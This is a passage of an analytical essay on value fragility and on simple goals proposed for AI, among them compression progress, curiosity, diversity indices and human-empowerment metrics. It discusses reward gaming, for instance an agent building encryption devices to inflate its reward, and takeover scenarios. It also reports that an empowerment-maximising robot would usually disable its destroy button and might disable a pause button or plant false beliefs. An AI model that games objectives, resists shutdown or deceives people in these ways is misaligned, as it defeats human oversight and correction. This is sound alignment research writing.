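Lai and Robbins assumed that the success rates never change. Suppose instead that the agent's favourite option stays at 60%, while the option it neglects usually succeeds 50% of the time but occasionally improves to 70%. The agent can find this out only by going back to it, and let us say that it needs about 100 trials to notice the improvement. If it checks too often, it wastes attempts on an inferior option. If it checks too rarely, it misses a better one for a long time. When an improvement comes once in every $M$ attempts on average, the total loss is smallest if the agent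 spends about

$$\sqrt{100/M}$$

of its attempts on checking. That is 1% if improvements come once in a million attempts, and 10% if they come once in 10,000.

So an agent in a world that keeps changing always spends some share of its effort exploring, and the early critic was right about such agents. But the laws of physics don't change, and a powerful agent can remove many other sources of surprise. The widget-making AI described earlier took control of its suppliers for this reason. To explore, the agent also needs only the ability to try an option again, so it could store a description of a human brain and build one whenever it had a reason to run a test, with no living people in between.

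Rivals give an agent a more lasting reason for variety. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock will lose to anyone who notices, and the safest strategy is to choose randomly, with equal chances for each move. Likewise, an agent whose factories all had the same design could lose them all to a single act of sabotage, so it might keep several designs even if one was slightly more efficient. Competition of this kind produces a variety of weapons, codes and defences, but it produces a variety of minds only if having different minds helps the agent compete.

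Life on Earth is the best evidence that a simple goal can produce variety. As the same critic pointed out, leaving as many offspring as possible is about as simple as a goal can be, yet pursuing it has led to an immense diversity of living things, including human minds. But evolution involves countless competing lineages, each adapting to its own conditions, rather than a single agent maximising a single total, and no lineage has ever been able to plan ahead and take over everything. Natural selection also doesn't tend to preserve what it produces, and nearly all the species it has produced are extinct.

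If several powerful AI systems with different goals shared the future, they would produce at least as many kinds of thing as they had goals. Carlsmith imagines an ecosystem of AIs that maximise staples, thumb-tacks and other office supplies, trading and fighting with one another. He grants that this may be better than a monoculture but asks how much better. If ten such AIs each controlled a tenth of the galaxy, the effective number of kinds would be ten, but there might still be no people.

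### Complex values and simple futures

Yudkowsky wants AI to inherit the complexity of human values partly because he thinks a simple goal would lead to a dull future. In his January 2010 post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that complex values could also lead to a dull future.

Dai imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a far stronger desire to fill the universe with orgasmium, another name for hedonium. As long as he has no means of doing this, the alien behaves much like anybody else. But if he hands his values to a superintelligent AI, the AI will fill the universe with hedonium, even though his values are no less complex than ours.

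People might be more like this alien than they realise. Dai suggests that most of what we want doesn't scale well with resources. A person can enjoy only so many friends, meals and holidays, and having a whole galaxy would not add much. If only a few human values can use a galaxy's worth of resources, those few will determine what most of the galaxy looks like.

Suppose an agent controls 100 billion planets and has ten goals. Each of the first nine is worth 1,000 units for the first planet devoted to it and nothing for any planet after that. The tenth is hedonium, which is worth one unit per planet without limit. The agent will give one planet to each of the nine and the rest to hedonium. The result is a monoculture by any measure that gives real weight to evenness, but human minds will survive if one of the nine goals is the survival of humanity. If hedonium were worth 1,001 units per planet,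 the nine goals would get nothing.

If only a few values scale, as Dai suggests, an AI with just those values might give people almost everything they want, and designers might be able to write those values down by hand. He acknowledges that this works only if values simply add together. If the worth of a galaxy of pleasure depends on its inhabitants also having freedom, the AI must care about freedom too, even though freedom takes up few resources. The plan would also not protect a small human reserve, because the value of such a reserve doesn't scale.

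Dai added that simple values don't have to produce simple outcomes, and commenters on the post debated this at length. One argued that filling the universe with hedonium would take interstellar travel, new ways of collecting energy from stars, nanotechnology, and perhaps wars with other civilisations, so a simple goal would lead to enormous complexity as well as a great deal of hedonium.

Others replied that the outcome would be simple in the technical sense of having a short description. A program could in principle go through every possible outcome and pick the one with the highest utility. If $K$ stands for Kolmogorov complexity, then

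$$K(\text{best outcome}) \le K(\text{set of possible outcomes}) + K(\text{utility function}) + \text{constant}.$$

The critic answered that a simple problem can have solutions with very long descriptions. For example, the equation $\sin x = 0$ has a solution at every whole multiple of $\pi$, and most large whole numbers have no short description. The two sides eventually more or less agreed that a simple problem can have complex solutions but will always have some simple ones. If many different outcomes would satisfy an agent's goal equally well, the agent could therefore end up with a complicated outcome.

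Kolmogorov complexity, however, is a poor guide to whether the outcome would be worth having, because random noise has about as much of it as anything can. If every paperclip in the universe had its own random pattern of scratches, a full description of that universe would be very long, but the universe would be no less dull. One commenter made a point that seems decisive, that people value the complexity of conscious minds and their societies, not that of machines built by an unconscious optimiser. A hedonium maximiser could need hugely intricate machinery without needing any friendships, families or arguments.

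### How fragile is value?

Yudkowsky treats boredom as one example of a more general problem. In *Value is Fragile* he also describes a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy most but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. Another example, also used in the complexity-of-value thesis, is a mind whose values leave out only consciousness, though he isn't sure that such a mind is possible. He doesn't think every omission would be this bad, but he claims that losing any one of several values would be enough to make the future worthless.

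An article on the old wiki of the forum LessWrong compares human values to a phone number. If you dial nine digits out of ten correctly, you don't reach someone who is 90% similar to your friend. But many descriptions are more like photographs, which are still recognisable after losing a tenth of their detail. The argument about fragility is largely about whether human values are more like phone numbers or photographs, and the answer may differ from one value to another.

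The loss from leaving boredom out of a utility function depends on how much repetition is worth. If only the first instance of a wonderful experience has value, a universe full of repeats is worth no more than that one instance. But if each repeat is worth even a thousandth of the first, a trillion repeats are worth as much as a billion first instances. Carlsmith's friends don't mind repetition, so by their values, leaving out boredom would destroy very little.

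Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, objected that the standard examples all involve a particular kind of mistake, as Carlsmith notes. In each, somebody lists human values and forgets one completely. Grace compared this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A modern machine-learning system that has studied many faces doesn't make that kind of mistake, and the faces it generates look very much like faces, even if they are slightly wrong. She suggested that an AI that learned what human flourishing looks like from many examples might be slightly wrong in the same harmless way.

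Her comparison is encouraging, but generating a face is different from maximising a score. An image generator produces pictures that resemble its examples. If researchers instead take a system trained to recognise faces and search for the picture it scores highest, they may get a strange pattern that no person would call a face. This can happen because the system learned to give real faces high scores without learning to give low scores to every pattern that isn't a face. A powerful maximiser with a learned model of human values would likewise search for whatever the model scores highest.

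One reply to Grace's objection is that the question "is value fragile?" has no answer until someone fills in the details. Fragility measures how much worse the future gets, by human standards, after a given change to the values of whoever is steering it. That depends on the change, which could be leaving out a whole value or adding a little noise to a learned model. It also depends on what happens afterwards, since either change might have very different effects on an agent that maximises without limit and on one that people can interrupt.

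Some small changes are safe even if the agent maximises as hard as it can. Suppose an agent's estimate of the value of each possible plan is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $V$ be the true value, $\hat V$ the estimate, $a$ the plan that the agent chooses and $b$ the plan that is really best. Then

$$V(a) \ge \hat V(a) - \varepsilon \ge \hat V(b) - \varepsilon \ge V(b) - 2\varepsilon.$$

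The first and last steps hold because the estimates are accurate to within $\varepsilon$, and the middle one holds because the agent chose the plan it rated highest. If values run from 0 to 1 and no estimate is off by more than 0.01, the chosen plan is at most 0.02 worse than the best one. This limit holds however intelligent or powerful the agent is, as long as its estimates stay that accurate.

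The difficulty is ensuring that the error is never large. An estimate of utility that leaves out boredom may be almost exact in ordinary life, where nobody can repeat one experience a trillion times. In a universe filled with replays of one experience, though, the estimate might be close to 1 when the true value is close to 0. A learned model can have the same problem if its errors are small on average, or in the cases its designers tested, but large elsewhere.

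The danger from a mistaken estimate depends on how hard an agent searches for the best option. Suppose there are a million possible futures, each with a true value between 0 and 1, and an agent estimates all of them correctly except one, which is worth 0 but which it estimates at 2. An agent that picked a future at random would have a one in a million chance of picking that one, while an agent that maximised its estimate would be certain to pick it. Researchers have proposed a compromise called a quantiliser, which chooses at random from the few per cent of options it rates highest. If it chose from the top 1%, or 10,000 futures, it would have a one in 10,000 chance of picking the bad one.

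Carlsmith's more general version of the fragility claim is that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong utility function tends to lead to worthless or horrible places. The usual argument for it is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Within a limited range of familiar options, a slightly wrong utility function may rise and fall with the right one. A powerful optimiser searches far beyond that range, where the two may be unrelated. If so, we should expect a world with the highest possible score on the wrong function to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter.

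Carlsmith doesn't regard this as a proof. Someone would still have to explain when and why the two functions diverge. The bound of $2\varepsilon$ applies when they can't diverge far, but they do in the example of the million futures. Nobody has shown which case is closer to a learned model of human values used by a superintelligence.

He also notices that the argument isn't limited to AI. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree on many everyday questions, but given unlimited power, the classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians might empty it. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure could each regard the other's hedonium as nearly worthless. If value were fragile to every small difference,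 nobody could trust anyone else with the future, or even their own self a year later.

Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks many people would make a far better future than a paperclip maximiser would. He worries about the scenario the argument depends on, in which one agent becomes all-powerful and rearranges the universe to suit its own utility function. People have never shared a utility function, but they live together tolerably well because laws, institutions and other people's power stop any one of them from doing this. A commenter on his essay added that if differences in values were dangerous in themselves, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, because it adds people whose values differ from theirs. The commenter doubted that population growth was bad for this reason, and so doubted the argument.

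Dividing power among many agents would not be enough to protect human minds, though. If all the powerful agents were indifferent to people, they might reach a peaceful agreement that leaves people out. Yudkowsky expects this because he thinks humans will be too weak to defend themselves and will have nothing to offer in trade. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this worry, but argues that agents with good values need only enough power to protect those values, not enough to rule everything.

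Much also depends on how quickly AI systems gain power. Grace pointed out that the standard fragility argument assumes an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its first set of values for ever. If AI systems gained influence gradually, people could keep correcting them, much as laws and social pressure already restrain companies and individuals whose aims conflict with everyone else's. The outcome would then depend on whether people could correct the systems' values faster than the systems gained influence. If they couldn't, any errors left when people lost control might be permanent, and the harm would depend on how large the errors were and how hard the systems optimised.

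## Simple goals that aim at variety

Designers who want a varied future could reward variety directly instead of hoping it arises as a side effect. People have proposed short utility functions that reward learning, complexity, curiosity, diversity or the number of options open to people. They usually defend a function by pointing out that good things, such as science and art, score well on it. But a powerful maximiser would look for whatever scores highest, which may be something the function's author never considered.

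### Compression progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber bases his proposal on the idea that understanding something means finding a shorter description of it. For example, a short program expressing Newton's law of gravity lets a computer store many observations of falling apples in far fewer bits. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an agent that records everything it observes and does. The agent has a compressor, a program that learns to store this record in as few bits as possible. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved.

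In symbols, let $h_{t+1}$ be the record up to time $t+1$, $p_t$ the compressor at time $t$, and $C(p,h)$ the number of bits that compressor $p$ needs to store record $h$. The reward is then

$$C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1}).$$

An agent in a dark room soon stops earning rewards, because its compressor can already predict that the room will stay dark. A screen of random static earns it nothing either, because there is no pattern to learn. To keep earning rewards, the agent has to find patterns it doesn't know yet but can learn. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to a given observer if it has a short description, and interesting while that description is getting shorter. He claims that this one drive explains much of science, art, music and humour. Physicists look for laws that compress their observations, and artists create new patterns for other people to discover.

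In that paper, Schmidhuber treats curiosity mainly as an aid to agents that also have other goals. According to Yudkowsky, Schmidhuber went further in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a New York conference on the future of AI, proposing compression progress as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. Yudkowsky objected from the audience that an AI could score much higher by building a device that encrypts a regular stream of data, displays the result, and later reveals the key.

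Suppose the device encrypts a trillion 1s with a 256-bit key. The result looks random, so the compressor needs about a trillion bits to store it. Once the device reveals the key, the compressor needs only the key, a decryption program and an instruction to write a trillion 1s, which might take a few thousand bits. The agent earns almost a trillion bits of reward without learning anything about the world outside the device. The device can then repeat this with a new key.

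This score would be hard to beat, because the agent's rewards over its lifetime add up to the number of bits its observations needed when they arrived, minus the number they need at the end. The best observation therefore looks completely random at first and later turns out to be trivial to compress. Scientific data do worse on both counts, because scientists can partly predict the data in advance and because the data contain noise that no theory will remove. An agent maximising compression progress would build as many encryption devices as it could watch, and would not need physicists or composers.

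Steve Rayhawk raised much the same objection using a pseudorandom number generator, a program that expands a short seed into a far longer sequence that appears random. Looks's *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* explains when the objection fails. It fails for an agent with unlimited computing power, which could try every possible seed until one reproduced the start of the sequence. A short program that did this would already count as a compressed description of the whole sequence, so learning the seed would save almost nothing. But trying every 256-bit seed could take about $10^{77}$ attempts, which no real agent could make. The objection therefore applies to agents with limited computing power, and Schmidhuber intended his principle for such agents.

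Looks suggests weighting data by importance, so that an agent gets reward for compressing the contents of books or images of faces but none for compressing pseudorandom sequences. He admits that this is less elegant but thinks it is closer to how human curiosity works, since people care about faces and relationships to begin with, and even music and mathematics build on bodily experience. This seems right, but the outcome now depends mostly on the weights. Somebody must decide how much each sort of data matters, including data from devices that nobody has invented yet, and Schmidhuber's function was attractive because it seemed to make such decisions unnecessary.

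Schmidhuber has since returned to the idea with Vincent Herrmann to solve a practical problem for AI systems that generate their own training data, which have to decide what to study before they know what they will learn. *Position* (Schmidhuber and Herrmann, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines interestingness as the compression progress a system can expect if it keeps engaging with something.

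Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out that simpler criteria fail. An agent rewarded for finding rare things ends up visiting everything equally often and then stops learning, while an agent rewarded for being surprised gets stuck watching television static. They instead track the length of the shortest description of some data that the system can find as it spends more computing time. The length falls in sudden drops, each of which is a discovery. They prove that the chance of another drop shrinks exponentially with the time since the last one, and they found the same trend in experiments with three simple kinds of computer program.

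This would help against some encrypted data, since the rule implies that a system should give up on a stream and study something else after a long time without progress. But a system that built the device itself would know that the key was coming and should expect enormous progress, so the device would be extremely interesting by the 2026 definition.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber also discuss letting a language model judge what is interesting, since it has learned human taste from its training text. They accept that this works in practice but doubt that it is enough for an AI meant to go beyond human knowledge, because an AI may learn nothing from things that people learn from. This is a good reason to prefer their criterion for training AI systems, but also a reason to doubt that a system following it would keep the world interesting to people.

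### Complexity

A contributor to LessWrong suggested in 2012 that many moral intuitions rest on a rough notion of complexity. Happiness that comes from art or friendship involves elaborate processing in the brain. Stimulating the brain with a wire and a battery bypasses that processing, and most people find happiness produced this way repellent. The contributor was describing how people think, not proposing complexity as a goal for an AI.

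Complexity adds up like an ordinary total only when the things being added have little in common. Two very different people are together about twice as complex as one. Two copies of the same person who parted a few minutes ago are barely more complex than one copy. With $K$ for Kolmogorov complexity,

$$K(n \text{ copies of } x) \le K(x) + K(n) + \text{constant}.$$

If a full description of one blissful mind takes $10^{15}$ bits, describing a trillion identical copies takes only a few dozen more, enough to write down the number of copies. An agent maximising complexity would therefore gain almost nothing by copying hedonium. MacAskill's Saturation View also discounts repetition, but does not rely on description length.

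Random noise scores higher on this measure than any mind could. The contributor agreed that maximising a person's complexity would mean heating them to the highest attainable temperature or dropping them into a black hole. They had in mind a different notion of complexity, under which both noise and perfect regularity would be simple, and admitted that the mathematics for it might not exist yet.

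Logical depth is one existing candidate. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe data as deep if its shortest known description keeps shrinking even after a great deal of computing time. A string of 1s isn't deep, because its shortest description is easy to find and quick to run. Random noise isn't deep either, because it never gets a shorter description. Living things might be deep, because they result from billions of years of evolution, but the outcome of any long calculation that has no shortcut is also deep. A depth maximiser could therefore avoid noise and still fill the universe with the final states of huge, pointless computations, none of which would need to involve a mind.

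Readers of the 2012 post raised an objection that applies to every measure of this kind. One of them pointed out that people want others to be happy for specific reasons, which merely happen to be complicated. We care that someone enjoys a painting, but not whether the numbers of red and black cars they passed that morning have a prime greatest common divisor, and we still wouldn't care if that rule were a thousand times longer.

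Another reader compared complexity with consistency. True beliefs are always consistent with each other, but making beliefs consistent doesn't make them true. Similarly, everything worth valuing may be complex without complexity being what makes it valuable. Fixing the measure would require specifying the right kind of complexity, which would bring back the list of goods the measure was supposed to replace.

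### Curiosity

In July 2023 Elon Musk described a plan for his new company, xAI, to build a maximally curious AI that tried to understand the universe. He suggested that this would be the safest kind of AI because humanity is "much more interesting than not" and Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which would require someone to decide whose morality to use.

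The blogger Scott Alexander replied that same month in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He sympathised with the aim, but noted that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and make half of humanity miserable to compare the two groups. Scientists have sometimes kept colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, but afterwards they returned to other experiments.

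Musk is also wrong to compare Earth with Mars. Earth is more interesting, but a maximally curious AI would compare it with everything else it could make from the same matter. Alexander asks whether humans are more interesting than intelligent lizard-people would be. Even if they are, after a thousand years of studying humans an AI might learn more from lizard-people. Humanity would survive on these grounds only if it remained the best available subject of study indefinitely, but an agent becomes less curious about any fixed subject as it learns.

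The AI might not need living people even while it was studying them. Alexander expects that it would scan everyone, destroy the originals as an inconvenience, and run simulations only as detailed as its questions required. It could learn a lot from simplified people, much as the game SimCity represents its citizens by little more than their preferences about traffic. In Musk's defence, human societies may be too unpredictable to simulate cheaply, so watching real ones could be the best way to learn about them for a while. But that would depend on the price of computing, and it would give the AI no reason to let people live as they chose.

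Musk also wanted the AI to seek truth. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that an AI that cared about truth above everything else would be lethal, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths. This is the same argument as the one about linear totals, with truths in place of happiness.

Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal in the first place. Developers could reward a system for behaving curiously and punish it for behaving incuriously, and it might then explore lost cities in the jungle and send probes to the moons of Neptune. But several different goals would produce the same behaviour in training:

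- The system might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, since there would then be nothing left to be ignorant about.
- It might be curious about things that exist but not about things that don't. It could then forbid people to have children, who would only make the world harder to know.
- It might be curious about complexity in the technical sense, and replace people with random noise.

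*maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on the same plan, argues that making an AI maximally curious would be essentially as hard as giving it human values, so the plan saves no work. That may be a slight overstatement, because people disagree much more about values than about what counts as curious behaviour. But the curiosity Musk had in mind is an interest in what people find interesting, together with enough concern for the subjects not to harm them. Specifying that would require specifying much of what people value.

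Alexander also points out that Musk could not take back a decision to make curiosity an AI's final goal. If he instead built an AI that followed his orders, he could order it to be maximally curious, and order it to stop if it began dissecting people.

### Diversity indices

A designer could also ask an AI to maximise one of the ecologists' measures of diversity. Since the basic Hill numbers ignore how much the kinds differ, a better candidate is the version that Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold devised to correct for similarity. As Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, explain, it requires a number $Z_{ij}$ for each pair of kinds, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If $p_j$ is the share of the population that belongs to kind $j$, then

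$$(Zp)_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j$$

is the average similarity between kind $i$ and a randomly chosen member of the population. Leinster and Meckes call this the ordinariness of kind $i$. Diversity is high when the average member is not very ordinary:

$$D_q^Z = \Big(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

The sum covers only the kinds that are present, and a larger $q$ gives less weight to rare kinds, as before. At $q = 2$ the formula becomes

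$$D_2^Z = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} p_i\,Z_{ij}\,p_j},$$

which is 1 divided by the average similarity between two members picked at random. If different kinds have nothing in common, we get the ordinary Hill numbers back.

Leinster and Meckes proved that, for any fixed list of kinds with a symmetric table of similarities, at least one way of dividing the population among those kinds gives the highest possible diversity for every value of $q$. That highest diversity is also the same for every $q$. A designer who wanted maximum diversity would therefore not have to choose $q$, which sets how much rare kinds matter.

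In a simple case the result looks sensible. Suppose a pond has one species of newt and two very similar species of frog. Giving each species a third of the population would make the pond two-thirds frog, so the best division is closer to half newts and a quarter for each frog species.

Leinster and Meckes note that the most diverse population may leave out some kinds altogether. Suppose there are three kinds of mind in a row, with human minds in the middle. On a scale where 1 means identical, neighbours have a similarity of 0.8 and the two end kinds have a similarity of 0.4. The most diverse population is then split evenly between the two end kinds and contains no human minds.

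| Share of each kind (end, human, end) | Average similarity | $D_2^Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.778 | 1.29 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.825 | 1.21 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0.700 | 1.43 |

In general, if humans have a share $m$ and the other two kinds divide the rest equally, the average similarity is

$$0.7 + 0.2\,m + 0.1\,m^2.$$

Diversity falls with every human mind added, so it is highest when there are none. The theorem shows that no other choice of $q$ would preserve them. Even at $q = 0$, the most diverse population contains only the two ends, although the ordinary Hill number there counts the kinds present and so would be higher with even one human.

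The best population includes no human minds because they resemble the minds at both ends. In a population split between the ends, each end has an ordinariness of 0.7, while a human mind would have 0.8. If the similarity between the ends were above 0.6, the best population would include humans.

The figure of 0.4 may be too low, since two kinds that each share 80% of something with a third should perhaps share at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% with each other. Similarities follow this rule when they are calculated from distances with the formula $Z_{ij} = e^{-d(i,j)}$, one of the options Leinster and Meckes describe. With three kinds in a row, the rule keeps the middle one in the best population. But suppose human minds are at the centre of three other kinds, each with a similarity of 0.8 to humans and 0.64 to one another. In an equal mixture of the other three, each has an ordinariness of 0.76, while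 humans would have 0.8, so the best population again leaves humans out.

Nobody knows whether human minds are in the middle. They might be at an extreme, and the index would then favour them. But the example shows that an agent maximising a respectable measure of diversity could remove a kind of mind because other minds resemble it.

Finding the best population can also take a lot of computing. Leinster and Meckes's general method checks every subset of the kinds, and each added kind doubles the number of subsets. A laptop solved cases with 25 kinds in a few seconds. *Maximum Solow--Polasky Diversity Subset Selection Is NP-hard Even in the Euclidean Plane* (2026) proves that a related problem, choosing the most diverse subset of a collection, is NP-hard even when the kinds are points on a flat surface, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in general. A real agent might therefore settle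 for a good approximation, but that gives no reason to expect its errors to favour humanity.

More worryingly, these indices, like the basic Hill numbers, depend only on proportions. Leinster and Meckes say that if half of a well-mixed forest burns down, its diversity doesn't change, however bad the fire may be in other ways. So a universe with one mind of each kind would score as high as one with a trillion of each. An agent that cared only about the index could make a small collection of specimens and stop. To get a large, flourishing population, the designer would have to add a term for quantity and decide how much diversity to give up for extra minds.

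The theorem also takes the list of kinds as given, whereas a powerful agent could invent new ones. It would look for things as unlike one another as possible, and would have no reason to restrict itself to minds unless someone had defined what a mind is. The table of similarities would also have to be filled in by a short rule, because a million kinds form about 500 billion pairs, too many to enter by hand. Biologists can use shared genes or the time since two species had a common ancestor. For minds, these rules would reward differences in ancestry or brain chemistry, but we presumably care about differences in thought and experience. Defining the similarities therefore involves most of the difficulty of saying what is valuable.

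### Human options

All the functions so far leave people out and rely on them turning out to be interesting, complex or different. Another approach is to put people into the function and let them supply the variety. It grew out of a measure called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that a person's choice of action can carry into the future state of the world:

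$$\max_{\pi}\; I_\pi(\text{action};\ \text{resulting state}),$$

where $\pi$ is the way the person chooses actions and $I_\pi$ is the mutual information between the action and what follows. Someone who can choose between eight doors, each leading to a different room, has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of empowerment. If all eight lead to the same room, they have none.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace this with a measure of how many goals a person could reach. They assume that the robot, as they call the AI, doesn't know anyone's actual goals and doesn't try to guess them, because people's goals change and can't be reliably inferred from what they do. It works instead from a wide range of goals that a person might have. If $V_h(g)$ is the probability that person $h$ would reach goal $g$ if they tried, the person's power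 is

$$W_h = \log_2 X_h, \qquad X_h = \sum_g V_h(g)^2.$$

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes that a person can reliably bring about. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has $X = 2$, which is one bit of power. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in all, can reach each outcome with probability 1/2, so $X = 4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$, which is zero bits.

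The measure also allows for human error. A robot maximising empowerment would give people as many options as it could, even if they were overwhelmed. Heitzig and Potham's robot assumes that people choose less reliably when they have more options, so it offers about $e^{\beta} - 1$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks what they want. For $\beta = 3$ this comes to about 19 options, from which the person would pick the intended one only about half the time. The robot may also ask for confirmation before carrying out an order, in case the person gave it by mistake.

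To combine people's power into one score, Heitzig and Potham give each person a contribution of $-1/X_h$. Someone with no choices contributes −1, someone with one reliable yes-or-no choice contributes −1/2, and someone with a thousand reliable options contributes −1/1,000. The contribution is concave in each person's options, so the robot raises the score most by helping those who have least. Taking away someone's last choice lowers the score by 1/2, and no gain by one other person who already has a choice can make up for it, because that person's contribution can't rise by as much as 1/2.

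A further transformation of the score discourages sacrificing power at one time for power at another, and the robot adds up the results over time with a discount for the future. It then maximises only softly, usually picking better actions but not always the best. Heitzig and Potham chose soft maximisation because their measure probably misses some important aspects of power, and hard maximisation could push those to extremes, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

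The idea was tested in a small grid-like world with one robot and one simulated person. The person wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door, but the robot didn't know this. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, only because opening the door gave the person more places to go. The function can therefore produce helpful behaviour even when the robot isn't told the person's goal. But a test with one person and one door can't show how the robot would handle conflicts between people, or how it would act on the scale of a galaxy.

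*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) better justifies the function by deriving most of its form from axioms, such as the requirement that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the score. It also replaces $-1/X_h$ with $-1/X_h^{\,\xi}$, where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the people with the least power. One person's loss of their last yes-or-no choice then outweighs any gains to up to $2^\xi - 1$ others who start with one such choice each. The paper reports no new experiments and leaves testing to a companion paper.

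With $\xi = 1$, as in the 2025 experiment, this protects the person against gains by only one other. If two others each went from two options to more than four, the robot would score higher by taking the first person's choice away. Protecting one person against gains by the other eight billion people would take a $\xi$ of about 33. The axioms require only that $\xi$ be positive, so somebody has to choose between these very different policies on moral grounds. The 2026 version has seven such parameters in all.

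Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the robot would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also disable a pause button if it thought its help valuable enough, and it might give people false beliefs about one another where this helped them to cooperate. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether all of these effects are undesirable, since the robot would cause them only when total human power rose as a result. This seems too relaxed about the destroy button, because if the robot's measure of power were wrong, people would want to overrule its judgement of its own usefulness.

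This function gives the robot a reason to keep people alive, because the dead can't pursue any goals. But it also gives the robot a reason to make people better at getting what they want, and Heitzig and Potham list improving human cognition among their aims. The robot could do this by teaching people or by redesigning their brains. A person who wanted to keep their old mind would lose that option but gain many others. After enough improvements, the same individuals might still be alive but no longer have human minds.

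Future people are a harder problem because each person's contribution to the score is negative, so adding a person always lowers it. Two people who each have a yes-or-no choice give a total of −1, and three give −1.5. If the list of people isn't fixed in advance, the robot has a reason to prevent births, and even to stop counting some existing people as human. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties over population ethics and over who counts as human when their approach is used on a very large scale, but the population problem already appears with three people.

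The function also rewards the robot for the options people have, however they use them. If everybody freely chose to live in the same way, the function would not penalise the resulting monoculture. Some would regard that as much better than an imposed monoculture, but a designer who valued variety for its own sake would have to add a separate reward for it.

In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) recommended having an AI learn human values in detail instead of relying on a simple design. Most of the repairs described here support that recommendation, because someone has to decide what matters in order to choose the weights on data, the right kind of complexity and the table of similarities. Those choices must also be correct for things that don't exist yet.

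The power measure is a partial exception. Much of the detail it needs is factual, such as how people behave when they have a given goal, and an AI could learn this by observation without anyone having to list what is good. But the designer must still choose the parameters, decide who counts as human, and divide the possible states of the world into goals, which affects how much power each person appears to have. Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually learns which goals people actually have and gives those more weight. That would make it more useful to people with ordinary goals, but it would rely on the knowledge of human goals that the original function was meant to do without.

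## Giving repeated copies less value

A designer could also keep a total, such as total welfare, but make it concave in the amount of each kind of life, so that each extra copy adds less. At some point the agent would then gain more by starting on another kind, even a slightly less efficient one. Scarce ingredients had a similar effect in an earlier example, but only because A became harder to make. Here the diminishing returns come from the agent's values, so they last however easy copying becomes.

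### How a concave objective divides resources

Suppose each unit of resources spent on kind $i$ produces $a_i$ units of welfare, and the agent spends $x_i$ units on it. Before adding up, the agent raises the welfare of each kind to a power $r$ between 0 and 1:

$$V = \sum_i (a_i x_i)^r.$$

At the best division, a little more spending must add the same value whichever kind receives it, or the agent could do better by moving resources from one kind to another. Extra spending on kind $i$ adds value at the rate

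$$r\,a_i^{\,r}\,x_i^{\,r-1}.$$

These rates are equal for all kinds when $x_i^{\,1-r}$ is proportional to $a_i^{\,r}$, which means that

$$x_i \propto a_i^{\,r/(1-r)}.$$

For kinds A and B, with yields of 1.00 and 0.99, a linear total gave B nothing. The new formula gives it these shares:

| $r$ | Exponent $r/(1-r)$ | B's share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 49.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 47.7% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 27.0% |
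| 0.999 | 999 | 0.004% |

If the agent adds up the logarithms of the kinds' welfare instead, each kind gets exactly half. The logarithm of $a_i x_i$ is $\ln a_i + \ln x_i$, so a kind's efficiency $a_i$ adds a constant to the score and doesn't affect the best division.

A slight curve is enough to protect B. With $r = 0.9$, doubling the welfare of one kind multiplies its value by 1.87 instead of 2, and B still gets nearly half the resources. But the exponent grows very quickly as $r$ approaches 1, and a kind far less efficient than its rivals can get very little even when $r$ is moderate.

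An agent can exploit this formula by multiplying kinds. With $r = 0.5$ and a yield of 1, devoting 100 units to one kind scores $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Devoting one unit to each of 100 kinds scores 100, and dividing the same 100 units among a million kinds scores 10,000. The easiest way to add kinds is to make trivial changes to the best one, such as changing the colour of the background behind a blissful experience. To close this loophole, the function has to account for how similar the kinds are.

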